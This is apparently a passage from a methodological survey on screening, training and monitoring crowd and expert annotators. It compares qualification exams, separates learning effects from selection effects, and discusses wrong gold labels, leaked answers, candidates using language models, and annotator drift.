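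| Project | Exam and pass mark | People who passed | 80% annotator passes | 95% annotator passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 50 items, kappa of 0.75 with gold labels | Not reported | 10% | 99% |
| Luo and colleagues | 50 videos, over 98% agreement on risk labels | 7 selected | Almost never | 8% |
| Kasner and colleagues | 5 texts, F1 above 0.5 | 50 of 230 | – | – |
| Kaskov and colleagues | 21 pictures, 18 correct | 1,138 of the 5,297 who finished | 37% | 98% |

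The figures for the first project assume two equally common labels, and the figures for the second cover only the risk label. The third exam isn't scored by counting right and wrong answers, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *D2VBench*, recruited people to review everyday moral dilemmas for a test of language models' values. Every applicant had to have a master's degree, so these were not typical crowd annotators. After a check of their background, applicants took a closed-book theory test and needed at least 85 points out of 100. They then labelled 50 samples alone and needed a kappa above 0.75 with the gold labels. Those who passed trained by practising repeatedly until their labels were consistent enough. They then took a final closed-book exam on 50 samples, which required a kappa of at least 0.75.

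The theory test screens for knowledge, and the labelling exam screens for the ability to apply it as the experts do. Allowing repeated attempts in the practice stage rather than the exam is a good idea, because candidates can practise as often as they like without getting several chances to pass by luck. Testing people before and after training could have shown how much they learned, but the paper doesn't report the scores.

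A kappa pass mark can be stricter than it looks when one label is rare. With 25 items of each kind, a candidate can make six mistakes out of 50 and still have a kappa of 0.76. With 45 items of one kind and five of the other, one mistake in each direction gives 0.78, but missing two of the five rare items gives 0.73 and the candidate fails. That strictness is useful if the rare label matters most. A project can avoid it with a balanced exam or a separate mark for each label.

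Luo and colleagues set by far the strictest mark. Taken literally, "over 98%" on 50 videos requires every risk label to be correct, since 49 out of 50 is exactly 98%. Candidates also needed more than 90% agreement on the times they marked and on their descriptions of the warning signs. Only people who almost never make mistakes can pass at this level, which is reasonable when the right answer is usually obvious. Two students with three hours of training had already matched the experts' risk labels on all 20 videos they were given. But the experts' consensus on the original 60 videos was 96%. If some of the remaining disputes were about risk labels and those videos went into the exam, a careful candidate could have failed for agreeing with the wrong expert. The paper doesn't report how many people took the exam, so we can't tell how many good candidates it turned away.

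Kasner and colleagues' exam had the opposite problem, because the researchers themselves found it hard to agree on the answers. After a tutorial, candidates marked errors in five texts, and the researchers scored them on how closely their marks matched the researchers' own in position and category. The pass mark was an F1 score of 0.5. The researchers had chosen the five texts from a set of 12, on which the average agreement among the seven of them was only 0.444. They picked the five by hand, so those texts may have been clearer than the rest. The pass mark screens out people who highlight the wrong passages or confuse most of the categories, but passing doesn't show that an annotator is accurate, and those who passed made many mistakes in the main work.

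Kaskov and colleagues screened the largest group and kept training separate from the exam. Of 7,765 people who began the five training tasks, 6,477 got at least three right and went on to the exam. Only about a fifth of those who finished it passed. The training threshold mainly screens out people who don't understand the instructions or can't use the interface, while the exam tests for steady accuracy on clear cases. Someone who is right 80% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing, so the exam would still let in a fair number of mediocre annotators. Kaskov and colleagues later used hidden gold items to remove 455 people. They also report that 1,436 annotators did the main work, which is more than passed the exam, and do not explain the difference.

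The pass rates shouldn't be used to rank these exams by difficulty, because the tasks and the applicants were too different.

### A Needle in a Haystack

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022; final conference version 2023) gives the fullest account of an exam for crowd annotators. The researchers wanted to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge computer-written summaries. All 200 candidates were in the United States and already had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

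The qualification stage began with training. Candidates read definitions of six qualities, such as whether a summary is grammatical and whether everything in it comes from the article. They tried examples, saw the right answers with explanations, and had to summarize the instructions in their own words. In the exam, they were given three articles with one summary each and answered yes or no for each quality, making 18 judgments in all. The researchers had labelled the same summaries. The last article also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers.

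Candidates passed if they followed that instruction and made no more than one mistake. By the formula above, someone who is right 80% of the time would make no more than one mistake about 10% of the time, and someone who is right 95% of the time about 77%. The 18 judgments covered only three summaries, so they weren't fully independent, and one confusing summary could have made a good candidate fail.

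The endurance stage tested whether candidates would keep going. They rated ten batches of four summaries, scoring each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it captured the most important information. The stage took about an hour. Anyone who finished all ten batches passed, whatever ratings they gave.

In the reference-based stage, the researchers tested the selected workers on a task like the real one. Workers compared each of 120 summaries with a reference summary and gave two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much of the summary appeared in the reference and one for how much of the reference appeared in the summary.

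| Point in the process | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification stage | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Began the endurance stage | 19 |
| Finished the endurance stage | 12 |
| Did the reference-based task | 8 |

More than half of the people who passed the exam were lost in the endurance stage, including seven who never began it. Those who stayed agreed with each other fairly well:

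| Task and group | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Endurance: 4 workers with no exam mistakes | 0.44 |
| Endurance: 8 workers with one exam mistake | 0.36 |
| Endurance: 3 researchers from outside the project | 0.20 |
| Reference-based: 8 selected workers | 0.53 |
| Reference-based: 276 new workers | 0.08 |
| Reference-based: new workers after statistical filtering | 0.38 |

The statistical filter estimated each new worker's reliability from the pattern of their answers and kept the best 19%. Keeping only those workers raised agreement a lot, but the workers chosen in advance still agreed more. The comparison with 276 new workers reflects both the selection and whatever people learned in training, so it doesn't show that the exam taught anyone anything. The selection also wasn't perfect, since one of the 12 workers selected agreed with the others much less than they agreed among themselves.

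The workers' scores agreed well with those of people from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted Mechanical Turk workers. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' scores with expert judgments on part of the data, the match was worse than they had expected. They concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness.

The workers may have failed to match the experts for several reasons. The exam had a gold answer for each judgment, but it asked for yes or no, while the later task asked for fine distinctions on a five-point scale. A worker could know what each quality means and still disagree with the experts about what deserves a 3. The endurance stage had no gold labels, so it selected people for patience. The three outside researchers' low agreement also suggests that the importance of information in a summary is partly a matter of opinion. If so, high agreement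 among the workers may reflect a shared habit rather than skill.

A project can avoid part of this problem by using the same scale in the exam as in the job and by checking accepted annotators against new gold labels before they start. If the job requires stamina as well as accuracy, the project can place gold-labelled items near the end of a long session and see whether the candidate's accuracy drops.

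### Wrong gold labels, leaked answers and language models

A wrong gold label can lower a good candidate's chance of passing by much more than its share of the items. In a 20-item exam with two possible labels and a pass mark of 18, a candidate who is right 95% of the time has a 0.92 chance of passing. One wrong gold label lowers that chance to 0.76, and two lower it to 0.43. Candidates who share the mistake behind the wrong labels lose no marks for it, so the exam will favour them over people who read the rule correctly.

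Projects can find many of these errors as they would in a pilot batch, by rereading any item that most good candidates get wrong in the same way. They should then rescore everyone, including people they have already turned away. Letting candidates challenge answers also helps, provided that any challenged item is then retired.

Leaked answers make the exam easier to pass. If a candidate who would normally get 80% of items right has seen the answers to eight of the 20, they need only ten of the other 12, and their chance of passing rises from 0.21 to 0.56. Le and colleagues had run similar tasks many times in the previous year and noted that returning workers can learn the training questions without cheating, simply through repeated exposure. For their experiment they used questions that had never appeared on a crowdsourcing platform.

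Zhang and colleagues showed candidates the answers to the training examples but told them they would not see the exam answers. This protects the exam items, but people who fail have little idea why. A compromise is to name the rule a candidate broke ("you accepted claims that the source doesn't support") without identifying the items. Drawing each exam from a larger bank also helps protect the items, as does replacing any item that suddenly becomes much easier for new candidates when the others do not.

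A candidate can also give the exam to a language model. Kasner and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 marked errors about as accurately as the crowd annotators who had passed their exam. Of the sampled marks, 49.5% of those from models were correct, against about 45% of those from people. One model, o3-mini, took 22 seconds per text, while people took 129. A candidate who pasted the exam texts into a model might therefore have done as well as an honest one and finished much faster. Current models are much stronger. An attention check like the one in *A Needle in a Haystack* is unlikely to catch such a candidate, because a model that reads the whole text will also find the highlighted instruction.

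If candidates use a model only for the exam, their scores are a poor measure of their own work. If they keep using it after they are accepted, the project pays for a model's labels and treats them as human ones, which is especially harmful when the labels are meant to check a similar model.

Hao and colleagues' closed-book rule addresses this only if somebody enforces it, which is difficult when candidates work at home. A short call is probably more reliable. The examiner picks two or three of the candidate's answers, asks for the reasons, then changes a detail in an item and asks whether the label would change. Someone who labelled the items honestly should find this easy, although the examiner has to allow for nerves and for people who label better than they explain.

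Project leads should also run the exam through a current model before any candidate sees it. If the model passes comfortably, an unsupervised exam can't show that a candidate has the skill. If annotators may use a model on the job, the exam should allow it too and include items that the model gets wrong, because it then needs to test whether candidates notice those errors.

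## Whether trained and tested annotators label better, and why

Annotators who have finished a training programme and passed an exam usually label better than people who have done neither. The training may have improved their labelling, or the exam may have removed people who would have done badly anyway. Many published figures can't separate these explanations, because they compare an untrained group with only those who finished the training and passed the exam.

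### Learning and selection

The learning effect is the whole group's average accuracy after training minus its average before. The selection effect is the accepted annotators' average minus the whole group's, with both measured after training. Together they make up the improvement that a project sees:

accepted annotators after training − whole group before training = learning effect + selection effect.

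Selection alone can look like successful training. Suppose that half the candidates label 80% of items correctly and half label 95% correctly, for an average of 87.5%. They take a 20-item exam with a pass mark of 18, which admits about 21% of the weaker candidates and 92% of the stronger ones. Nobody has learned anything, but the accepted annotators average 92.3% accuracy.

Now suppose that the project trains everyone before the same exam, and that the training raises the weaker half from 80% to 88% and does nothing for the stronger half:

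| Illustrative data | Exam only | Training, then exam |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group before | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Whole group after | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| Accepted annotators | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Learning effect (points) | 0 | 4.0 |
| Selection effect (points) | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Annotators accepted out of 100 | 57 | 74 |

The accepted annotators are almost equally accurate in both projects, but the training helps 17 more people pass. Comparing only the accepted annotators' accuracy would make the training look useless. Whether those 17 people matter depends on how easily the project can replace them. An English-language project on a large platform can test more candidates, but MENLO had one expert for each of 43 language varieties, so rejecting one meant finding another qualified speaker.

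Exam scores overstate the accuracy of the accepted group, because lucky candidates are more likely to pass. In the exam-only project, the accepted annotators would average 95.2% on the exam, almost three points above their true accuracy. A candidate who is right 80% of the time and passes will have scored 92% on average. Measuring the selection effect properly therefore requires new gold-labelled items that were not used to decide whom to accept.

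### Five rounds of practice on camera motion

One large reported gain comes from a study of video labelling rather than text labelling. *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CameraBench, a dataset of about 3,000 short videos for testing whether AI models can recognize how a camera moves. The researchers recruited more than 100 people, about half of whom had film-making experience. The others included designers, freelancers and students of subjects such as literature. To produce the gold labels, at least five experts labelled each of about 800 videos and discussed them until they agreed.

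Newcomers often confused zooming in with moving the camera forward. An instructor can teach them that a zoom enlarges the whole scene evenly, while moving the camera forward makes nearby objects grow faster than distant ones. Other rules are conventions that even a film-maker would have to learn. Under the guidelines, for example, a camera that points straight down and glides towards the top of the frame is moving forward relative to the ground.

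Participants attended lectures by the researchers and then took five exams of 30 videos each. After every exam they got a PDF report showing their answers beside the gold labels, with their mistakes marked in red. One sample report shows 284 correct answers out of 450, or 63%. Anyone who still had doubts could ask the researchers. The programme took 20 hours on average, and the project hired only people who completed all five rounds.

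Lin and colleagues report that this training improved accuracy by 10–15%, for experts and non-experts alike. Their supplement gives 15–20% for what appear to be the same five rounds, without explaining the difference. Both figures are presumably in percentage points, and the lower one is safer to rely on. Even that is a big improvement, comparable to the gap of a little over 15% between people with film-making experience and the others. The figures exclude videos with complex or ambiguous motion, so they measure progress only on clearer cases.

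Dropouts could account for part of the gain. The paper doesn't say how many people left before the fifth round, or whether the early averages include them. The following invented figures show how much this can matter:

| Illustrative data | Number of people | First exam | Fifth exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the programme | 60 | 71% | 77% |
| Dropped out | 40 | 56% | – |
| Everyone who took the exam | 100, then 60 | 65% | 77% |

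The bottom row suggests a gain of 12 points, but the people who stayed improved by only 6. Even 6 points may be too high for the whole group, because people who are making progress have more reason to stay. If the 40 who left would have learned nothing, the average gain from learning across all 100 would be 3.6 points. Comparing the first and last scores of the same people removes most of the distortion caused by people leaving, and a project that has kept its exam results already has the data to do this.

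Some participants would also have improved through repeated testing alone, without any lectures or reports. By the fifth exam, participants had answered the same kinds of question about 120 videos and knew the labelling tool well. Such improvement is real learning, but it would mean that the project could have saved the instructors' time. The later videos could also have been easier. If average scores on individual videos vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, two random sets of 30 videos will typically differ in difficulty by about 4 points. That difference is too small to explain a gain of 10 to 15 points, but it could explain much of a gain half that size.

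The participants very probably learned to match gold labels rather than merely to agree with each other. How much of the gain came from the instruction, rather than from practice or from participants dropping out, is unknown.

Lin and colleagues also compared two versions of the guidelines. About 20% of participants saw only written definitions, while the rest also saw example videos and difficult cases. People with the fuller guidelines did significantly better, and even cinematographers found the examples helpful. But the paper doesn't mention random assignment. The text-only group seems to have been the first 20 recruits, who labelled 30 videos before the researchers had written the detailed guidelines, and later recruits may have been better annotators to begin with. The fuller guidelines also added several things at once, so the comparison can't show whether the videos alone helped.

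### One failed annotator in SC-G4

The SC-G4 project, in which annotators judged and corrected GPT-4's answers, is closer to ordinary language-model evaluation, but it is very small and did not use crowd annotators. Chen and colleagues started with five undergraduates from English programmes. The students practised on 20 items and then took a 100-item test, which one of them failed. To pass, a student had to judge at least 90% of GPT-4's answers correctly, and at least 90% of the gold answers they wrote had to be acceptable.

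| Stage | Annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 20 items | 5 | 81.0% |
| Test, 100 items | The same 5 | 90.2% |
| Test, without the annotator who failed | 4 | 92.5% |
| First round of the real work | 4 | 96.7% |

The 9.2-point rise from 81.0% to 90.2% may not accurately measure how much the students learned. Chen and colleagues describe the first figure as an average accuracy "by majority vote" and the second as an average of individual scores. Majority votes are usually more accurate than the people who cast them, so if that description is right, the comparison understates what the students learned. But the description may be a mistake. A majority vote on 20 items can only score a multiple of 5%, whereas 81% is exactly what five people would average if they got 81 of their 100 judgments right. If the first figure is such an average, both figures are averages of individual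 scores and the comparison is fairer.

It would still be weak evidence, because the students labelled different items each time and the test items may have been easier. With only 20 items in the first trial, the margin of error on 81% is between 8 and 17 points, depending on how often the students got the same items wrong. The true gain could be close to zero or twice as large as it appears.

The step from 90.2% to 92.5% is much easier to interpret. The only difference between the two rows is that one person's answers are missing, so the 2.3-point gain is a selection effect. Five people at 90.2% make 451 correct judgments and four at 92.5% make 370, so the failed annotator made 81. That is too far below the pass mark to be just bad luck. Luck probably adds little to the other four scores either, because the test is long.

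The 96.7% in the last row shouldn't be counted as further learning. Chen and colleagues measured it against the final dataset, which is the annotators' own work after checking and revision, so any mistake that nobody noticed counts as a correct label.

If we take the first step at face value, learning contributed about four times as much as selection. That ratio might be very different in an open crowd. All five students had a similar education, and the project rejected only one of them. The exam in *Un-Doubling Diffusion* rejected about four-fifths of the people who finished it, so selection could have contributed far more there.

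### Trained crowds compared with earlier ones

Two projects had trained annotators redo work that an earlier crowd had done badly. Both found large improvements, measured against experts' labels, but each changed several things at once.

*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) introduced gated instruction, in which people must correct every mistake in a tutorial before they can start work. The *Cicero* project later used the same method. In the 2016 study, annotators read news sentences and marked whether each one stated a person's nationality or where the person was born, lived or died. The official guidelines accept only what the sentence says directly, so a sentence saying that someone works in a city does not count as stating that they live there, even if they probably do.

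The tutorial introduced the relations gradually, and each practice sentence came with immediate feedback and an explanation. Annotators then answered five questions with known answers, and those who got most of them wrong had to leave. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong when they don't understand the rules. They also checked accuracy during the work and removed anyone who fell below 80%.

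The 10,000 sentences had already been labelled once, by a crowd working for Angeli and colleagues in 2014. Two of the researchers behind gated instruction checked both sets of labels on 200 random examples. They agreed on 87% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Precision is the share of marked relations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct relations that annotators marked:

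| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of 2014 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Gated instruction | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Half of the relations the earlier crowd marked were wrong, compared with about a quarter under gated instruction. A simple classifier trained only on the gated-instruction labels reached an F1 score of 0.40 on a separate test set, compared with 0.31 with the earlier crowd's labels.

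The new result is a gain over an already screened crowd. Angeli and colleagues had put two questions with known answers in every set of 15, thrown out the work of people who failed too many of them, and taken the majority vote of five annotators. Precision rose by 27 points and recall by only 8, which suggests that the new annotators had learned to stop making plausible guesses.

But the screening questions tested the same rules, so they would also have removed people who kept guessing. The paper doesn't report how many people the screening removed, and no group took the tutorial without being screened. Liu and colleagues found that people who started with high accuracy generally stayed accurate throughout the session. This is consistent with early selection being worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the tutorial made them accurate. The researchers also typically kept only the sentences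 on which two annotators agreed. If they did this before checking quality, some of the improvement came from dropping difficult sentences.

*Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (Roit, Klein and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) addressed a different problem, incomplete annotation. Its annotators wrote questions and answers about the verbs in a sentence. For a sentence saying that around 47 people could be arrested, including a councillor, one question is "Who might be arrested?" and the answers are "47 people" and "the councillor". An untrained crowd had produced a large dataset of this kind in 2018 but had missed many of the possible questions.

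The researchers first opened the task to everyone, then invited the people who did reasonably well to train. These recruits read short guidelines and annotated two rounds of 15 verbs. After each round, they got detailed feedback by email, based on a comparison with expert annotations. The training took each recruit about two hours and a trainer about half an hour. The researchers kept 11 of the 30 people who took part.

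To compare the datasets, the researchers merged the old and new annotations for 100 verbs. Three of them then selected, corrected and added answers without knowing which dataset each one came from. After a manual check of the scoring, the results were:

| Annotations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained crowd, 2018 | 86.4 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| Trained and selected crowd | 88.0 | 95.5 | 91.6 |

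Nearly all the improvement is in recall, and training may not be the main reason for it. In 2018 one person wrote all the questions for a verb, and others only checked them. In the new project two people wrote questions independently, and a third merged their work. If each annotator finds 70.5% of the answers and they miss answers independently, two together will find 1 − 0.295² = 91.3%. The second annotator could therefore account for most of the increase, even if nobody had been trained or rejected. This estimate is surely too high, because two people will often overlook the same difficult answer, but the result still can't be credited to training without further evidence.

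The new guidelines also told annotators to split a list into separate answers, which the older guidelines had left unclear. Some of what counted as an omission in 2018 was therefore not a mistake under the older guidelines.

Roit and colleagues scored all 30 recruits in two rounds but did not report two figures that would have helped separate the effect of learning from the effect of selection. The first is the change in the recruits' average score between rounds, which would have estimated how much they learned from the first round of feedback. The second is the gap in second-round scores between the 11 selected recruits and all 30, which would have estimated the effect of selection.

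Both comparisons are also between a new crowd and one from an earlier year. Because platforms change, the people available in 2016 may have been better or worse than those available in 2014, regardless of training.

### Randomized comparisons

A randomized experiment avoids this problem by drawing every group from the same crowd at the same time. In *Better Crowdcoding*, Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021) tested training without an exam, so no difference between their groups could come from rejecting low scorers. Participants labelled 30 online posts as civil or uncivil. "Uncivil" covered both insults and telling people to stop expressing their opinions.

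The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- A control group saw only a short description of each label.
- A codebook group also read a 572-word page of rules and examples, and saw a summary of it above every post.
- A training group practised on seven posts. After each one, they learned whether they were right and read a detailed explanation.
- The remaining group got both the codebook and the training.

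The experiment was run once with 217 students and once on Mechanical Turk, where 677 people completed it. A team of trained students produced the gold labels, discussing every disagreement.

Budak and colleagues conclude that training improved accuracy but the codebook did not, even though the team that made the gold labels had used the same codebook. Many participants may have skimmed the page of rules. The training explained much the same ideas, but people had to apply them seven times before they could go on. Liu's team reached a similar view from experience and recommended teaching complex guidelines in small pieces, with a test after each.

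The result seems to conflict with the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. But Röttger and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and their control group had a much vaguer task. In the civility experiment, even the control group had a usable definition of each label, so a codebook had less to add. The civility researchers also picked posts of varying difficulty, including some their own trained team had struggled to agree on.

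The evidence for training is also mixed. Among the students, the four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the conclusion seems to rest mainly on the crowd workers. The student experiment may have been too small. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a comparison between 108 people with training and 109 without it will reliably detect a difference of about 4 points but will often miss a smaller one. The Mechanical Turk experiment could detect a difference of about 2 points, which seven practice posts might well produce.

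Dropout could have reintroduced some selection on Mechanical Turk, where 106 of the 783 people who agreed to take part did not finish. If careless people were more likely to quit when they had to do the training, the training group would end up with better annotators. Doroudi and colleagues' web-search experiment showed that a project can check for this by comparing how many people left each group.

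Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) randomly varied more of the process. Adam, in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, a summary for a Virginia Tech course, describes four tasks on Mechanical Turk: estimating how many people are in a picture, rating the sentiment of tweets, finding the word that doesn't belong in a list, and judging whether tweets about world events are credible. The researchers tried three ways of improving the work:

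- Screening consisted of a reading comprehension test.
- Training showed workers examples and had them pass some practice items before they could start.
- A bonus doubled the pay for an answer that matched the majority.

Screening and training both helped, and combining them with a bonus gave the best results on the picture and sentiment tasks. The bonus had the least effect of the three, and adding it to screening or training brought no significant improvement, perhaps because workers who don't understand a rule can't apply it correctly even for double pay. A bonus for matching the majority can also reward a mistake that most people make.

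The comparison groups make the benefits harder to judge. According to Adam, nearly all the methods significantly beat two groups on those two tasks. One group was offered only the bonus, and the other consisted of workers Amazon had admitted because they had completed 100 tasks and had a 95% approval rate. But both groups did worse than ordinary workers with no bonus and no entry requirement, so the methods' advantage over ordinary workers must have been smaller.

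Workers with good records did poorly. Selection helps only if the criterion is related to accuracy, as reading comprehension apparently was and a high approval rate was not. Nahum and colleagues had a similar experience years later with workers whose approval rates were even higher.

Workers in this experiment had to pass the practice items before they could begin, so the training also tested them. Because workers were assigned at random, the experiment shows that training and testing together improved labeling, but some of the improvement may have come from excluding people who failed or gave up. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers would have had to score those people too.

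The experiment is also more than ten years old, and the crowd was already changing then. Adam notes that untrained workers were right 55–80% of the time, compared with at most about 40% on similar five-choice tasks a few years earlier. A project that trained its annotators during those years and compared them with an older crowd could have found a large improvement even if the training did nothing. Today, annotators can easily pass a reading comprehension test by using a language model.

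A more recent randomized experiment, by Milička and colleagues (2025), found that feedback made people better at recognizing machine-written text. Participants didn't have to pass an exam, so the improvement is good evidence of learning rather than selection. However, the task had no complicated guidelines, and participants didn't have to explain their answers.

### Which designs can separate learning from selection

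The strongest design randomly assigns candidates to training or no training, then scores all of them, including those who would fail the exam, on the same new gold-labelled items. If few people drop out, any difference beyond chance is a learning effect. The civility and machine-text experiments come closest to this design. A project can also give both groups its usual exam. If training only helps more people pass, as in the invented example at the start, the trained group will have more accepted annotators, but they will be about as accurate as those accepted from the untrained group.

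Randomly assigning annotators to a training package with its own entry test, as in the 2015 Mechanical Turk experiment, is a weaker design. It shows that the package improves the labels, which may be all that a project needs to know. It can't show that the annotators learned anything, because the entry test could have improved the labels by screening out weaker annotators.

Testing the same people before and after training is weaker because there is no untrained group, but it is much easier to organize. CameraBench and the first step in SC-G4 are of this kind. Swapping the test items removes one of the main weaknesses. Half of the candidates take set A before training and set B afterwards, and the other half take them in the opposite order:

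| Illustrative data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the candidates | 70% on set A | 84% on set B |
| Second half of the candidates | 76% on set B | 78% on set A |

Set A is 6 points harder than set B. A project that gave everyone set A before training and set B after it would report a gain of 14 points, and the reverse order would produce a gain of 2. Giving half the candidates each order and averaging the two gains produces the true figure of 8. Swapping the order can't remove the effect of practice. To account for that, the project would need some candidates to take both tests without any training in between.

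Scoring a group with and without its rejected members, as SC-G4 did, measures the effect of selection well but does not measure learning. The comparison costs nothing because the project already has the scores. The only refinement needed is to test the people who passed on a fresh set of items.

Comparing a trained crowd with an earlier untrained one gives weaker evidence about causes, even though some of the largest improvements, those from gated instruction and controlled crowdsourcing, were measured this way. The comparison can show that a new process as a whole gives more correct labels, but not whether the improvement comes from training, screening, an extra annotator, better guidelines or a different crowd.

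Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement figures from 96 studies of word meanings, prosody and phonetic transcription. Whether annotators were trained and how intensively both predicted agreement, as did the subject area, the number of categories, the number of annotators, the purpose of the annotation and the method of calculating agreement. Projects that invest in training probably also differ in many other ways, such as having more money or more experienced staff. The analysis also measured agreement rather than correctness.

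## Checks after acceptance

An exam score reflects one sitting, but a project uses labels that annotators produce over the following weeks. Annotators get tired, hurry to finish, or forget rules that rarely come up. The items can change too, so someone who passed an exam on news articles may later have to check claims against medical leaflets full of tables. Experience can also shift an annotator's judgment, so a reply that would have earned a 4 in the first week gets a 3 in the fifth. A change in how someone labels over time is called drift, and it can make labels better or worse.

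### Falling agreement after training

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga et al., 2026), three university students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. They had first practised on 65 tweets in two rounds, discussing their disagreements in between. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa (which assumes that people who guess use every label equally often), fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

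Harder tweets don't seem to explain the decline, since agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana. But the annotators gave the same label several times in a row more often, which may mean that they were paying less attention. Runs of the same label averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels in training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise is modest, because the final mix of labels in random order would give runs of about 1.6.

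Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest fall came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. A project that monitored only speed would have flagged a problem too early and then missed the later drop in agreement.

The best predictor of agreement was how much time separated the three annotators' labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar state of mind, and they recommend a short window for finishing each batch. But students who label a tweet within a minute of each other may also be sitting together and discussing it, even though they were supposed to work independently. In that case,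 the higher kappa is inflated and the lower one reflects their independent work. Without gold labels, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

### Practice, confidence and competence

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether annotating changes the annotators. Twenty-five annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the others were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the same 30 again from scratch.

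| Measure | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on techniques, everyone (alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement, experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement, non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Minutes per text | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Consequences listed per text, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 |
| Consequences listed per text, non-experts | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Certainty about their answers (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.92 |

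The overall change in agreement was not statistically significant. Experts' agreement rose by 0.02, but only two experts labelled each text, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference between the groups was that experts described more consequences of the influence the second time, while non-experts described about as many as before.

The 11% fall in time per text was significant. The annotators may have been faster partly because they had seen the texts before, although they also got steadily faster on the new texts in between.

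Agreement stayed stable even though many individual labels changed. On average, annotators kept only 65% of their technique labels from the first round, and they kept the label "liking" just 41% of the time. They often replaced it with a more specific technique, which may be a sign of learning.

Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the later labels were more useful to language models. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled examples and scored, from 0 to 1, how far its answers overlapped with the annotators' labels on the main set of texts. With 30 examples, it scored 0.521 using the first labels and 0.536 using the second. With three examples, the difference was only 0.001. A small Llama model scored 0.268 when trained on the first labels and 0.275 when trained on the second.

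These gains are weak evidence that the labels became more correct, because the same annotators labelled both the test set and the main set. They labelled the main set after a calibration session that followed the first round, so their second set of labels would resemble the main set more closely even if they had only settled into shared habits.

The annotators' ratings of their own competence rose by more than half a standard deviation, but on a separate questionnaire about workload, they rated their performance lower than before. The researchers think that learning had made the annotators more aware of their mistakes, which is plausible.

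Self-reported competence is weak evidence of accuracy because an annotator who has misread a rule has no reason to feel unsure. After applying the wrong rule 200 times, an annotator can easily mistake familiarity for skill. Help from a model can also create false confidence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, most groups that saw a model's suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed hidden comprehension checks about as often as people without suggestions.

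### Hidden gold items and repeated items

A hidden gold item looks like ordinary work, so it shows how annotators label when they don't know they are being checked. Suppose one item in 20 is a hidden gold item, and the project reviews anyone who gets three or more of their last 20 gold items wrong. This rule flags 79% of annotators whose accuracy has fallen to 80%, and wrongly flags 8% of those still at 95%. But an annotator must label 400 items to see 20 gold ones, so a decline may affect several hundred labels before the project notices.

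Easy checks can miss a decline. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes people who sorted 200 pictures into categories, with ten attention checks mixed in. One annotator, who was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures before deteriorating sharply, passed only six checks. Another declined in the second half of the session but still passed eight, which was enough. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such declines are.

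Attention checks usually catch people who have stopped reading but not those who have forgotten a rule, so hidden gold items should cover the rare rules and known traps, as the exam does. When a new kind of item arrives, experts should label some examples first so that the project can include them among the hidden items from the start. Projects also need to replace hidden items regularly, as they do exam items. They can draw new ones from work that experts have already reviewed with little extra work, as long as each item goes only to people who haven't seen it.

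A project can check annotators without gold labels by repeating items they labelled earlier and seeing whether they choose the same label. This measures only consistency, so it doesn't catch a mistake that an annotator makes both times.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, gave each of two annotators 80 hidden repeats. The first annotator chose the same label both times for 61 of them, and the second for 67. The second annotator labelled 5.6% of items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The repeats barely showed this shift, since only two of this annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. Projects should therefore also track how often each annotator uses each label.

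The items were in random order, so this drift affected all groups of papers about equally and distorted comparisons between them less. Random order also matters when comparing language models. If annotators grade one model's replies in the first week and another's in the fifth, a change in their standards will look like a difference between the models.

### Inspecting a batch

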